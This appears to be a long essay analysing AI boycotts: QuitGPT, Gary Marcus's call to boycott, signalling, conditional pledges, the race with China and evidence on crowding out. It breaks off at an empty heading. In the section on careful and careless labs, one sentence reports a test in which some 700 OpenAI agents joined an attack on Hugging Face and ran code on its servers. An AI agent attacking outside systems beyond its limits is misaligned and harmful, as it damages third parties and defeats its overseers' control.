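The timing of the change suggests that the backlash caused it, and so does the content, since mass surveillance was one of QuitGPT's main complaints. The change also fits King's research, in which companies give way when media coverage is heavy and their reputation is already suffering. But customers were only part of the backlash. OpenAI's own employees objected, journalists asked hostile questions, and its closest rival was winning praise for refusing. Any of these pressures might have been enough on its own. The employees may well have worried Altman more than the customers did, because leading researchers are hard to replace.

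OpenAI also gave up little by agreeing to the amendment. It kept the contract and its place on the classified network, and if the Pentagon had already accepted limits similar to Anthropic's, the amendment mostly clarified what OpenAI had said the contract meant. The boycott probably contributed to the new wording, but there is little reason to think cancelled subscriptions alone would have produced it.

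QuitGPT originally objected to political donations, and there is some evidence that boycotts can reduce these. *Blacklisted Benefactors*, a study of companies' campaign contributions, found that boycotted companies gave significantly less as a result, and that politicians refunded a larger proportion of their donations. However, Brockman donated his own money, so OpenAI could not satisfy its critics simply by cutting a company budget. According to Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock market listing and Brockman's donations were still in the news.

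### Did it slow AI development?

QuitGPT wasn't trying to slow AI. OpenAI could have met all of the campaign's demands, by cancelling its contracts with the Pentagon and ICE and persuading Brockman to stop donating, and still have trained the same models on the same schedule. The campaign's objection to Leading the Future was its closest connection to the pace of development, because that group opposes stricter regulation, which might slow the labs.

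The campaign also sent people to other frontier labs. It recommended some smaller services that it considered more private, such as Lumo and Confer, but it suggested Claude and Gemini too, and warned only against Grok. Claude's rise to the top of the app chart suggests that many people took the advice. Like the drivers who replaced a Tesla with a rival's electric car, they took their business away from one company but continued to support its industry.

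Showing that QuitGPT slowed development would require evidence that frontier labs as a group lost revenue, that OpenAI or another lab spent less on training as a result, and that a model came out later than it otherwise would have. The app figures don't establish even the loss of revenue. OpenAI released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 later the same year. Nobody knows when they would have appeared without a boycott, but there is no sign in the company's spending that it held back.

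A boycott meant to slow AI development would look more like the one Gary Marcus called for in September. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) says labs should stop building, or at least releasing, systems that nobody can rely on to follow instructions, until they find a way to make such systems trustworthy. He doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but he fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. He calls a boycott a last resort because he has lost faith in the government.

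Marcus asks for a much larger sacrifice than QuitGPT did. QuitGPT had a film star's support, a news story that ran for days and a free alternative that many people thought was better, and it still can't show how many subscriptions it ended. People who follow Marcus would have to give up Claude and Gemini too, and stay away until the labs solve a problem they admit they don't know how to solve.

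## Can a boycott too small to hurt revenue still work as a signal?

A boycott that costs a lab almost nothing, which critics dismiss as merely symbolic, could still matter if it changed how investors, researchers, politicians or the public behaved. So far there is little evidence that refusing to use AI has had much of this effect. Public resignations and local opposition to data centres have drawn a much stronger response.

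### Investors

Investors want to know whether people will pay for a lab's next product, so a wave of cancellations could worry them more than the lost revenue would justify. But a small wave is hard to notice because so many people cancel anyway. Egan and colleagues' study of US card records suggests that ChatGPT loses roughly 3.3 per cent of its subscribers a month between their sixth and twelfth months. If that rate held for all 100 million paying users, 3.3 million would leave in an ordinary month. A boycott that added 100,000 cancellations, spread over the month, would raise that total by 3 per cent.

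It is less clear whether free users help OpenAI. In the comments on NickLaing (2026), *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, one person leaned towards thinking they do, because high usage makes it easier to raise money. Another replied that free use also lowers the share of users who pay, which investors may dislike. Either effect would be tiny in a small boycott. If a million subscribers dropped to the free tier, the paying share would fall from 8.33 to 8.25 per cent.

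Investors are more likely to learn about a small boycott from the news than from a lab's figures. They have reacted to public hostility when it threatened construction. CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* (2026) linked concern about AI and data centres to the November midterm results and to sharp swings in share prices. Morgan Stanley, as summarised in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley* (2026), expected demand for AI to hold but thought some data-centre projects might slip from 2028 to 2029. A local authority can delay a data centre whether or not residents cancel their AI subscriptions.

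### Staff

One blogger who cancelled ChatGPT in June 2024 expected the lost subscriptions to make no difference, but hoped to discourage good researchers from joining OpenAI unless it clearly reformed, for example by dismissing Sam Altman. If a few researchers chose to work elsewhere, OpenAI might be a distant third in five years rather than the leader.

Part of the argument appealed to the researchers' own interests. OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares unless they signed lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Shares are worth less if the company might not treat their owners fairly, so recruits had reason to be wary. That could put off even someone with no fear of AI. But the argument would be just as good from a blogger who kept paying for ChatGPT, so cancelling only showed that this blogger was serious.

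The argument is also more about which lab leads than how fast the labs move. The blogger encouraged researchers to work at Google DeepMind and felt comfortable paying for Claude. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, and the industry was spending far more on new models than in 2024. There is no evidence that recruitment explains why Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Even if it did, the researchers would have helped another lab build frontier models.

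Lab employees seem to have influenced customers more than customers have influenced them. *Cancelling GPT subscription* (adekcz, 2024) cites the departure of safety-minded employees from OpenAI as a reason to stop paying. Employees hardly need customers to warn them about AI. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

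Employees might learn from a boycott how outsiders regard their work. Some leaders care about this. Willison (2026) quotes one, evidently from Anthropic, who called the public's negative view of AI "a big problem" and blamed a long-standing lack of trust in companies and governments. But a company can respond to a bad reputation with advertising, as Meta did in July with a campaign promoting optimism about AI (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*). Nobody seems to have measured whether public disapproval makes researchers turn down jobs.

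### Politicians

Giving something up could show a politician that a voter cares about an issue, which a survey answer does not. But most American voters still have other priorities. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16 per cent named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7 per cent in December 2025, while 60 per cent named inflation and the cost of living.

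Politicians responded quickly when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post had more than 100 million views within days. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

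Local opposition to data centres has had more tangible results. Lichtenberg reports that it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict building. A one-year delay to a project would be far longer than the one-week delay that ten million cancellations might cause, but it would affect only one site, and the company may find another.

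None of these politicians appears to have been reacting to a consumer boycott. One reader of the 2024 blog post thought that writing to politicians to support regulation would be more helpful, because the public shouldn't have to guess which AI developer is the most responsible. People can do both, and a campaign that keeps in touch with its boycotters could ask them to write.

### The public

A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Economists call this costly signalling. People who only want attention can call AI dangerous, but they usually wouldn't stop using a helpful tool to support the claim.

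Suppose that half of the people who warn about AI are sincere, and that 30 per cent of the sincere ones refuse to use it but only 3 per cent of the others do. Out of 1,000 such people, 150 sincere and 15 insincere ones would abstain. A listener who learns that a speaker abstains can then raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker is sincere from 50 per cent to 91 per cent (150 out of 165).

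Those percentages are invented, and the signal is much weaker if abstaining is easy. A programmer who gives up Claude may lose hours of work every week, but someone who never liked chatbots loses nothing, and a subscriber who switches to a good free tier loses little.

For the signal to work, other people also need to know about the sacrifice. *Understanding the householder solar panel consumer* (2023) argues that a green purchase makes similar choices by other people more likely, and that telling people about it may sometimes matter more than the purchase itself. Unlike solar panels on a roof, the lack of a ChatGPT subscription isn't visible to neighbours, so abstainers have to tell people about it.

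Talking about a boycott does seem to recruit some people. One commenter on NickLaing's post had switched from ChatGPT to Claude despite not being particularly convinced by Rutger Bregman's reasoning. The commenter admitted that being repeatedly prompted to consider switching had probably worked. However, the commenter was still paying a frontier lab after the switch.

Coxon gave up far more than a boycotter who stops using a chatbot, and even his sacrifice did not convince everyone. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) objected to the way he was "presented as a kind of Good Samaritan" and called him a "random guy". The sacrifice also does not explain why so many people read his post, since Mrinank Sharma resigned from the same company in February with a similar warning and reached only about a million views in the first two days.

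Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing, since opposition to data centres had grown. Repetition may also have contributed, because people find a claim more plausible when they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon's huge audience is therefore not evidence that he was right, and a popular boycott wouldn't be either.

### Gary Marcus's call

Marcus published his call for a boycott on 9 September 2026, during the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had just backed Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

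Marcus accepts that there is no plan, but he fears catastrophe more than extinction because he thinks humans are too resilient and too widely spread for machines to kill them all. He thinks the problem is that people are giving too much power to unreliable systems, not that the systems are too clever.

He wants labs to pause what he calls "incorrigible AI". He uses the term for AI that people cannot trust or align with human values, though other writers usually use it for AI that resists correction. In the meantime, he wants labs to stop giving it internet access. He does not object to older kinds of AI such as search engines and route planners, which he says have never unexpectedly hacked a website.

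Marcus would lift the ban if the labs got "their house in order", either by making language models follow instructions reliably or by starting again with deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input. He also wants better political answers, including a deal with China. He opposes a permanent ban on AI, or even on superintelligence.

It would be hard to tell when the labs had met his conditions. Language models could make fewer mistakes every year and still make some, and he doesn't say how low the error rate must be. A lab that wanted the boycotters back would not know exactly what to do, and the boycotters might disagree about when to return.

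There is no count of how many people followed his example. The essay had 124 likes and 55 comments early on, while Hubinger's post had 38,500 likes on X, a much larger site. A like doesn't show that anyone cancelled a subscription, and some people probably cancelled without liking or commenting.

In June, before the essay appeared, Cecile (2026) argued in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that AI threatens terrible harm but that "we cannot boycott it out of existence". She thought boycotts and similar measures might help without solving the problem. Marcus is asking for only a pause, but he would still need far more people than seem to have joined.

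### Critics who keep using AI

In October 2026 Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Verb, said at a CNBC event that people who call themselves anti-AI or anti-data-centre are all using AI. He predicted "a heck of a crossroads" if they had to choose between losing ChatGPT and keeping the data centres. He has a reason to play down the criticism, because Verb helps people sell their personal data to buyers that include AI developers.

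Beschloss's remark was his opinion, and there are no percentages for how people would choose, although TechSpot's headline about it, *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), could easily be mistaken for a poll question. Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?* then reported Reddit users' reactions, but people who choose to comment there are not a representative sample.

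Polls show that some critics of AI also use it. Boudreau found that 55 per cent of Americans used AI at least once a week, 51 per cent viewed it unfavourably and 58 per cent would not support a data centre in their community. The first two figures add up to 106 per cent, so at least 6 per cent of Americans use AI every week and view it unfavourably. By the same reasoning, at least 13 per cent use it every week and would not support a data centre in their community.

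The overlap is probably much larger than those minimums. It is even consistent with the figures that everyone who views AI unfavourably uses it weekly, but the differences between age groups make that unlikely. Three-quarters of people aged 18 to 34 use AI every week. Adults under 55 are almost evenly divided about it, while those aged 55 and over view it unfavourably by 56 per cent to 36. Much of the dislike therefore comes from people who probably use it less.

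### Does a weak boycott mean weak opposition?

A failed boycott would be poor evidence that people don't mind what a lab is doing, though the lab could cite it as proof. There are good reasons to oppose AI development and still use AI, because one person's refusal changes very little, whereas a law would bind everyone. Similarly, a commuter can vote for a tax on driving and still drive to work until it passes.

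People may also object to future models without objecting to present ones. Sloan supported a march to stop AI development but stressed that this was not "a call to outlaw language models". Someone with that view could consistently use today's chatbots every day, except that doing so gives the labs money and encouragement.

A failed boycott is also little evidence that opposition is weak, because boycotts can fail even when opposition is strong. Suppose nine in ten boycotts fail when opposition is strong, and 99 in 100 fail when it is weak. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should lower the chance of strong opposition from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent after a failure. Journalists and politicians may well react more strongly than that, which is a risk for anyone who announces a boycott and attracts few people.

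Opposition to local data centres is strong. In May 2026 Gallup found that 48 per cent of Americans strongly opposed one in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, at the University of Virginia, asked people who did not support a local data centre what payment would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 per cent wanted more than $1 million. The payments were hypothetical, so respondents could name any price, but $10,000 is about 40 times the annual cost of ChatGPT.

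It is less clear how much of this opposition concerns AI itself. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants in an experiment, and concluded that people judge the other three on their merits but use data centres to judge the whole AI industry. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose 12 points in four months while broader views of AI hardly changed. Boudreau found that the most common worry was energy use and higher bills. Many opponents might therefore be satisfied with cheaper electricity, even if the labs kept training more powerful models.

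### Designing a boycott that people notice

Another reader of the 2024 blog post proposed a boycott lasting perhaps a month, led by a well-known organisation with a plan for recruitment and publicity. If 100,000 subscribers took part, they would withhold only $2 million, so almost all of the boycott's value would be as a signal.

A shared starting date would make that signal much easier to detect. At the ordinary rate estimated above, about 110,000 people cancel ChatGPT each day, so 100,000 boycotters leaving on the same day would nearly double that day's cancellations. OpenAI would see the increase at once, but outsiders would have to rely on estimates or on what the company chose to publish. If the boycott also had a set end date, OpenAI would know when it would be over. An open-ended boycott is more of a threat, but people tend to gradually return without anyone announcing that it has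 ended.

Bregman argued that successful boycotts "picked a single target". Commenters pointed out that he gave only one example, the Montgomery bus boycott, and no evidence of how much it contributed to ending segregation. NickLaing added a case from Uganda's Gulu district, where churches, mosques, charities and local government campaigned for three years against spirits sold in 15-cent plastic bags and won a ban. The cheapest drink there now costs twice as much.

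The Ugandan campaign shows the value of a narrow goal, but it succeeded by changing the law and did not depend on drinkers giving anything up. A boycott of one AI lab has another problem, because customers can switch to a rival. Organisers could still name one company for publicity and ask everyone who leaves it not to subscribe to a competitor.

Boycotters would also need to decide what to demand. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon for not explaining what people should do about the danger. A boycott based only on moral disapproval similarly gives a lab no specific action to take. A lab could more easily respond to a demand for something outsiders can check, such as a public promise not to train models above a certain size if its rivals promise the same.

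A political message may bring in more people but put others off. One commenter who disliked Trump's movement still thought QuitGPT was wrong to open with Greg Brockman's donation to it. Another replied that people need strong feelings to keep up a boycott, and that an appeal designed to avoid offense would motivate nobody. The second commenter is probably right about recruitment. But a campaign for slower AI development may need laws that both parties support, and Republicans could easily dismiss a campaign that began as a protest against Trump.

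### Pledges that depend on numbers

Many people might join a boycott if they knew that enough others would. Organisers can ask them to sign a conditional pledge, which takes effect only when the number of signatures reaches a threshold. Suppose that 100 people work in the same office and feel as follows about giving up AI:

| People | When they would give it up |
|---|---|
| 10 | Whatever the others do |
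| 30 | If at least 40 people do so in total |
| 30 | If at least 70 people do so in total |
| 30 | Never |

Without a pledge, the first ten people stop using AI and nobody follows, because ten is too few for the others to join, so nine in ten of their colleagues appear not to care. With a pledge, the first two groups sign, and their total of 40 is enough for the second group to take part. The third group brings the total to 70, which is enough for them too, so the boycott is seven times as large even though nobody's opinion has changed.

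The boycott could also collapse quickly. If three people in each of the two conditional groups break their promise, only 64 are left, which is too few to bind the rest of the third group. Once they go back to using AI, 37 remain, which is too few to bind the second group, so the boycott shrinks to the original ten. Organisers can reduce this risk by waiting for more signatures than the threshold requires, or by asking everyone to commit for a fixed period, such as three months. They could also keep the count private until it reaches the threshold, so that a failed pledge doesn't reveal how little support it had, but then people couldn't see it growing.

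### Employers and universities

An institution's decision covers many users at once. One reader of the 2024 post pointed out that if a boss is vaguely considering AI subscriptions for a team, an employee's brief remark may be enough to change the choice of supplier. Persuading an employer not to buy 200 subscriptions at $20 a month would withhold $48,000 a year from the lab. If the employer bought them from another frontier lab instead, the switch would do nothing to slow development.

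Institutions can also send a clearer signal than individuals, because they can publish their reasons and outsiders can often check whether a contract has ended. Universities also have some influence over the labs' staffing, since they train the researchers the labs want to hire. But a ban would take the tools away from students and employees who disagree with it, and a university might fear that its graduates would be at a disadvantage. A conditional pledge could ease that fear. Ten universities, for example, could each agree to let their contracts lapse only if the other nine did the same, so none would have to give up the tools alone.

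## Could refusing to use the newest models make matters worse?

People who join a boycott give up useful tools even if it doesn't slow AI development. Some people who fear advanced AI as much as the boycotters do therefore think abstaining is a mistake. They argue that it would weaken the people trying to make AI safe, or help the companies and countries that care least about safety.

### What abstainers give up

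In the 2024 discussion about cancelling ChatGPT, one commenter argued that individuals who boycott an AI company generally hurt themselves much more than they hurt its revenue or reputation. The commenter advised people to "use the most powerful AI tools" but admitted to not justifying that advice.

For someone who wants to slow AI, a better test is to compare what they would lose by refusing to use the newest AI with the harm their payment would do. The offsetting model measures that harm as the donation to AI safety that would cancel it out. For a $240 annual subscription, the median estimate is about $14 and the mean about $209.

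Suppose a freelance bookkeeper saves an hour a week with a paid chatbot and values that hour at $30. Over 50 weeks, the time saved is worth $1,500. Subtracting the fee and the higher estimate of harm leaves $1,051, so giving up AI altogether would cost more than it saves.

But few people have to choose between the newest model and nothing. If a free or older model saved nine-tenths as much time, the subscription would add only $150 of value for $240, and the bookkeeper should cancel even without any worry about AI. To justify both the fee and the harm, the paid model would have to add $254 to $449 of value a year, or 17 to 30 per cent of the value of the time it saves. Some people in the 2024 discussion reasoned this way. One thought the free version of ChatGPT was good enough that a subscription would add little, and another had switched to Claude once its best model scored about as well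 as OpenAI's. A programmer who works with AI agents all day, though, would probably have good reason to keep paying.

The objection is strongest for people who work on AI safety. If 1,000 of them gave up the best tools and became 5 per cent less productive, the field would lose the equivalent of 50 researchers. Their cancelled subscriptions would total $240,000 a year, about 0.0005 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Meanwhile, the people building new models would keep using the tools.

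A boycott could exempt this kind of work. One commenter who used to work on climate change noticed that the people most effective at fighting it still take international flights, and wondered about using ChatGPT for work but not for entertainment. That would preserve most of the tool's value. However, someone on a flat-rate plan who stops using it for fun still pays the full $20, so the lab loses money only if it charges by usage.

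People who refuse to use new models also risk losing touch with what they criticise. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2024 would have a poor idea of what the models of late 2026 can do. Cecile, a programmer and critic of AI, writes that she once shared other critics' scepticism about AI's importance but changed her mind because of what she has since seen and heard for herself. Users can also test models, which is hard to do without access. Another reader of the 2024 post encouraged people to write prompts that would show which models are safer and more reliable.

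Most critics could probably stay informed, though, by spending a few hours with each major new model rather than subscribing all year. Some of their complaints, such as that a lab has no plan for controlling superintelligence, don't depend on using AI at all.

### Would a donation do more good?

The commenter who recommended the most powerful tools also claimed that donating less than $1 a month to AI safety would offset a ChatGPT subscription. This is close to the offsetting model's median estimate of $1.20 a month, but far below its mean of $17.40. The modeller decided to round up and donate $1 for every $1 spent on Claude.

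People who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about how large a donation would do as much good as cancelling a subscription, even if they agree about everything else. Suppose again that a month's delay would lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 1 in 100,000, which made one permanent cancellation worth a 1 in 540 chance of saving a life. If a good charity can save a life for $5,000, a single donation of about $9 would do as much good. If the month's delay lowered the risk by 1 in 1,000 instead, the donation would have to be about $930.

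Comparing a donation with a cancellation can also mislead, because someone who cancels can donate the $240 they save each year. To do as much good as someone who does this, a subscriber must donate the same amount plus enough to offset the harm of subscribing. The total is $254 a year using the model's median and $449 using its mean. The bookkeeper could afford this by spending the 50 saved hours on paid work, but a subscriber who spends them watching television would have to find the money elsewhere.

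It is also uncertain what the donation would achieve. One sceptic pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, already funded a lot of AI safety work, so a small donor's money would go to projects the foundation had passed over. The donor's defender thought good projects must remain unfunded because AI companies spend so much more than safety groups. Neither had evidence about particular projects.

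Some people think offsetting a harm doesn't excuse it, even if the offset is as large as the harm. One of them compared it to eating factory-farmed meat and giving to animal charities. An advocate of offsetting replied that eating one animal and saving another still leaves the first one dead, whereas an AI subscription and a donation affect the same risk to the same people. On this view, nobody is worse off if the donation lowers the risk by at least as much as the subscription raises it.

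This is a good reply if the donation works, but nobody can check whether $14 or $209 has lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe. Someone who doubts the offset has a reason to avoid doing the harm at all. And if AI safety charities do so much good for so little money, that is a reason to donate to them with or without a subscription.

### Careful and careless labs

A boycott of all frontier labs could hurt the more careful ones most. Many people who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, or over the Pentagon deal in 2026, moved to Claude. Anthropic's subscribers are therefore probably more willing than other labs' subscribers to join such a boycott.

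Suppose that worried customers provide 10 per cent of a careful lab's revenue and 2 per cent of a careless one's, and that half of them leave. The careful lab loses 5 per cent of its revenue and the careless one loses 1 per cent. If both labs' spending triples every year and each cuts its spending in proportion to its lost revenue, the boycott delays the careful lab by 17 days and the careless one by three, so the careless lab gains two weeks. The gap would probably be smaller in Anthropic's case, because consumers provide at most a fifth of its revenue, and worried consumers would have to make up at least half of its consumer business to provide a tenth.

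Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, discusses a similar argument by the blogger Scott Alexander. He suggested that when people worried about AI safety criticise AI companies, they mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful ones, and reckless companies build advanced AI first.

The argument assumes that some labs are meaningfully safer than others, and there is some evidence for that. Dario Amodei and about ten colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic because they thought they could do better safety work together, and Anthropic later turned down the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI has had some alarming failures. The campaign website *Do not accept* cites a Reuters report from August 2026 about a test in which some 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and got their code running on its servers.

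But the same website criticises Anthropic for breaking a promise to pause any development it could not make safe. Anthropic dropped the pause in 2026, arguing that it made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. A lab that is careful only while it can keep its lead doesn't offer much protection. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knows how to control a superintelligence. Evan Hubinger admitted this about Anthropic in September, and Marcus writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been just as candid a few days earlier.

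People who pay Anthropic for safety's sake can argue that someone is going to build these systems, so the most careful company should be in front. It would have more influence over laws and industry standards, and its success might show rivals that customers value caution. But the offsetting modeller saw no strong reason to think that extra revenue would raise total spending on alignment, and expected, without much confidence, that speeding up Anthropic would be bad. Grace adds that winning a race is futile for the more safety-minded team if it doesn't know how to make the result safe enough for people to survive. Claude's success also gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release something better.

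The more careful lab still seems the better choice for someone who will pay for a frontier model anyway. But that does not show that someone who could do without one should subscribe to help the careful lab win.

A boycott might also damage relations between labs and the people trying to make AI safe. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that campaigning for regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She replies that many AI researchers share the concern about catastrophe. She also points out that people outside the AI safety community could campaign instead. The novelists and translators who oppose generative AI, for example, have no friendships with lab staff to protect.

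### What about China?

Most of the labs that a Western boycott would hurt are American. Alexander argued that efforts to slow AI would slow the United States more than other countries, leaving developers elsewhere to decide how carefully AI is built and whose values it serves. Marcus expected the same objection to his boycott and quoted the political commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who wrote that it was "meaningless for the US to self-regulate when China continues advancing".

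Chinese labs are close enough to American ones for this to matter. They make many of the most popular open-weight models, though the best open-weight model was still well behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. That difference is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because not every open-weight model is Chinese and a lab may keep its best model private.

The risk of losing the lead to China depends on the size of the boycott. Ten million people giving up all frontier labs' products would delay OpenAI and Anthropic by about a week. If every consumer left, the delay would be a little over four months, which might erase a four-month lead but not a six-month one. Critics cannot consistently claim that a boycott is too small to slow American labs and also that it would let China win.

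Marcus answers the objection by saying that "it is time to make a deal with China". He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that if labs feel they have to build something dangerous because China will build it anyway, they had better be very sure that China will. But the US government would have to negotiate the deal, and Marcus calls for a boycott partly because he has lost faith in that government.

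Grace questions whether the two countries are in an arms race at all. She imagines two players who each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then adds a chance that, if anyone builds, both players lose ten units in a disaster instead. One player's average results are:

| Chance of disaster | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
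|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If there is no chance of disaster, building is better whatever the rival does, which is what people usually mean by an arms race. If disaster is certain, building is always worse. If the chance is 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other.

Let p be the chance of disaster. If the rival waits, building gives 9 − 20p on average, which is negative when p is above 45 per cent, so waiting is better above that point. If the rival builds, building gives −1 − 10p and waiting gives −10, so building is better until p passes 90 per cent.

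Those thresholds depend on invented payoffs, and a disaster that killed everyone would be far worse than a loss of ten units. If each player lost 100 units instead, waiting would be the best response to a waiting rival once p passed about 8 per cent. But the other threshold would stay at 90 per cent. A player whose rival was certain to build would still do better to build, because the rival would already have exposed both of them to most of the danger.

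The game is therefore a much clearer argument for an agreement than for a boycott in one country. Grace accepts that holding back in the hope of a better outcome may not make sense when the other side is racing, but thinks it could work when combined with communication. She also points out that if China is the only reason the United States doesn't restrain its labs, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

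A more detailed model of hers gives some support for slowing down even if the rival doesn't. Each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. The best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than that chance.

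A boycott takes away money that a lab could spend on either speed or safety, rather than moving its effort from one to the other, and a lab under pressure might cut its safety research first. Grace also warns that her models "probably aren't very good". She concludes only that it is far from obvious whether a country should speed up or slow down, and that small changes in the assumptions can change the answer.

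She has some evidence that countries can hold back without a treaty. Human cloning and genetic engineering could make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. AI is a harder case because companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it and armed forces want to use it.

### Does abstaining distract people from regulation?

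People who cancel ChatGPT may feel that they have done enough and lose interest in regulation that could slow the labs far more than a boycott. Researchers call this crowding out and have studied it mainly in climate policy, with conflicting results.

The best-known evidence that individual action can reduce support for government action comes from Japan, which encouraged people to save electricity after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student, asked about 12,000 people whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of the surveys included a checklist of things people did to save energy. According to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017), people who received the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax.

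Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it before. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with just one very easy action had no effect, but people who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15 per cent less likely to support the tax. The effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment.

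The act of recycling can have a similar effect. In *From plastic bottle recycling to policy support* (2016), Truelove, Yeung and colleagues randomly assigned 283 American students to recycle a water bottle, throw it away or do neither. Democrats who recycled the bottle were less supportive of a green fund for their campus than Democrats in the control group. Republicans and independents showed no such difference.

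People may also support a demanding policy less when an easier one is available. In one American experiment, 70 per cent of respondents backed a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55 per cent did when they could also choose to enrol households in renewable energy plans by default. In a later experiment, support for the tax was 60 per cent when the easy policy was described first, and 72 per cent when respondents were also told how little that policy would achieve. A boycott campaign that is honest about how little it can achieve might therefore reduce support for regulation less than one that promises to bring down OpenAI.

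*Why common climate messaging often backfires*, from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, describes an experiment with nearly 4,000 Americans in which people who learned which personal habits cut emissions most became less willing to vote for climate policies or join demonstrations. Wejryd's *Demobilizing Effects of Political Consumption* reports an experiment with 410 people in which shopping for political reasons reduced willingness to take part in politics. Political shopping is closer to a boycott than saving electricity is.

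Other experiments did not find this effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed different mixtures of personal and government measures to more than 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Seeing more personal measures did not lower support for government action in either country. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* describes three US surveys of nearly 6,000 people in total. Reminding people of what they had already done made them feel they had done more of their share, but did not make them less willing to act collectively.

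Studies that combine many experiments suggest that the average effect is close to zero. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) found that adopting one green habit lowered support for policy by a hundredth of a standard deviation, which would reduce support for a law from 50% to about 49.6%. *More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) combined studies of 26,613 people and found a negligible effect on other green behaviour and a possible small increase in people's intentions to do more. These averages may hide larger effects in opposite directions.

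Most of these studies measured people's answers within minutes, but *Gateway or getaway?* (de Moor and Verhaegen, 2020) followed 1,538 politically active people in Flanders for over a year. Those who expressed their politics through more of their everyday choices, such as what to buy and how to travel, later became slightly more active in other ways. The largest possible difference was 0.23 points on a three-point scale for activities such as protests and petitions, and 0.16 on a four-point scale for activities such as contacting politicians.

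Concern seems to explain the increase. People who changed their habits for environmental reasons became more worried about the environment, and people who were more worried were more likely to sign petitions and contact politicians. The most committed showed no sign of having run out of time or energy for politics. But the participants were already politically active, and some other change in their lives could have made them both shop differently and protest more.

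### Would AI boycotters lose interest in politics?

Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI, but the climate studies give some idea of when crowding out is likely. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour reduced support for a policy only when the policy's costs fell on individuals rather than industry and people did not connect their behaviour to their values. When they did make that connection, support for climate policy rose.

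Neither condition fits an AI boycott well. A law limiting the training of frontier models would directly cost AI companies money, although customers might later pay more or wait longer for new products. Someone who gives up a useful chatbot because they fear what its maker will do has probably thought about their values. Werfel warned against applying his findings to people who spend their lives campaigning.

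The risk seems greater for casual participants. Someone who deletes an app because a celebrity suggested it might feel they have dealt with the problem, much like the people who ticked boxes in Japan. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting a personal act as a step towards a larger goal. An AI campaign could do this by telling people that cancelling will achieve little unless governments also act.

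Organisers may lose more time than participants do. Cancelling a subscription takes a few minutes, but running a national boycott could occupy a small organisation for a year, leaving it less time to draft legislation or meet politicians. A survey of boycotters would not measure that lost time. The effort could easily be worthwhile if the boycott recruited thousands of people who went on to campaign for a law, but it would be wasted if they cancelled and took no further action.

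### Who would replace the lost customers?

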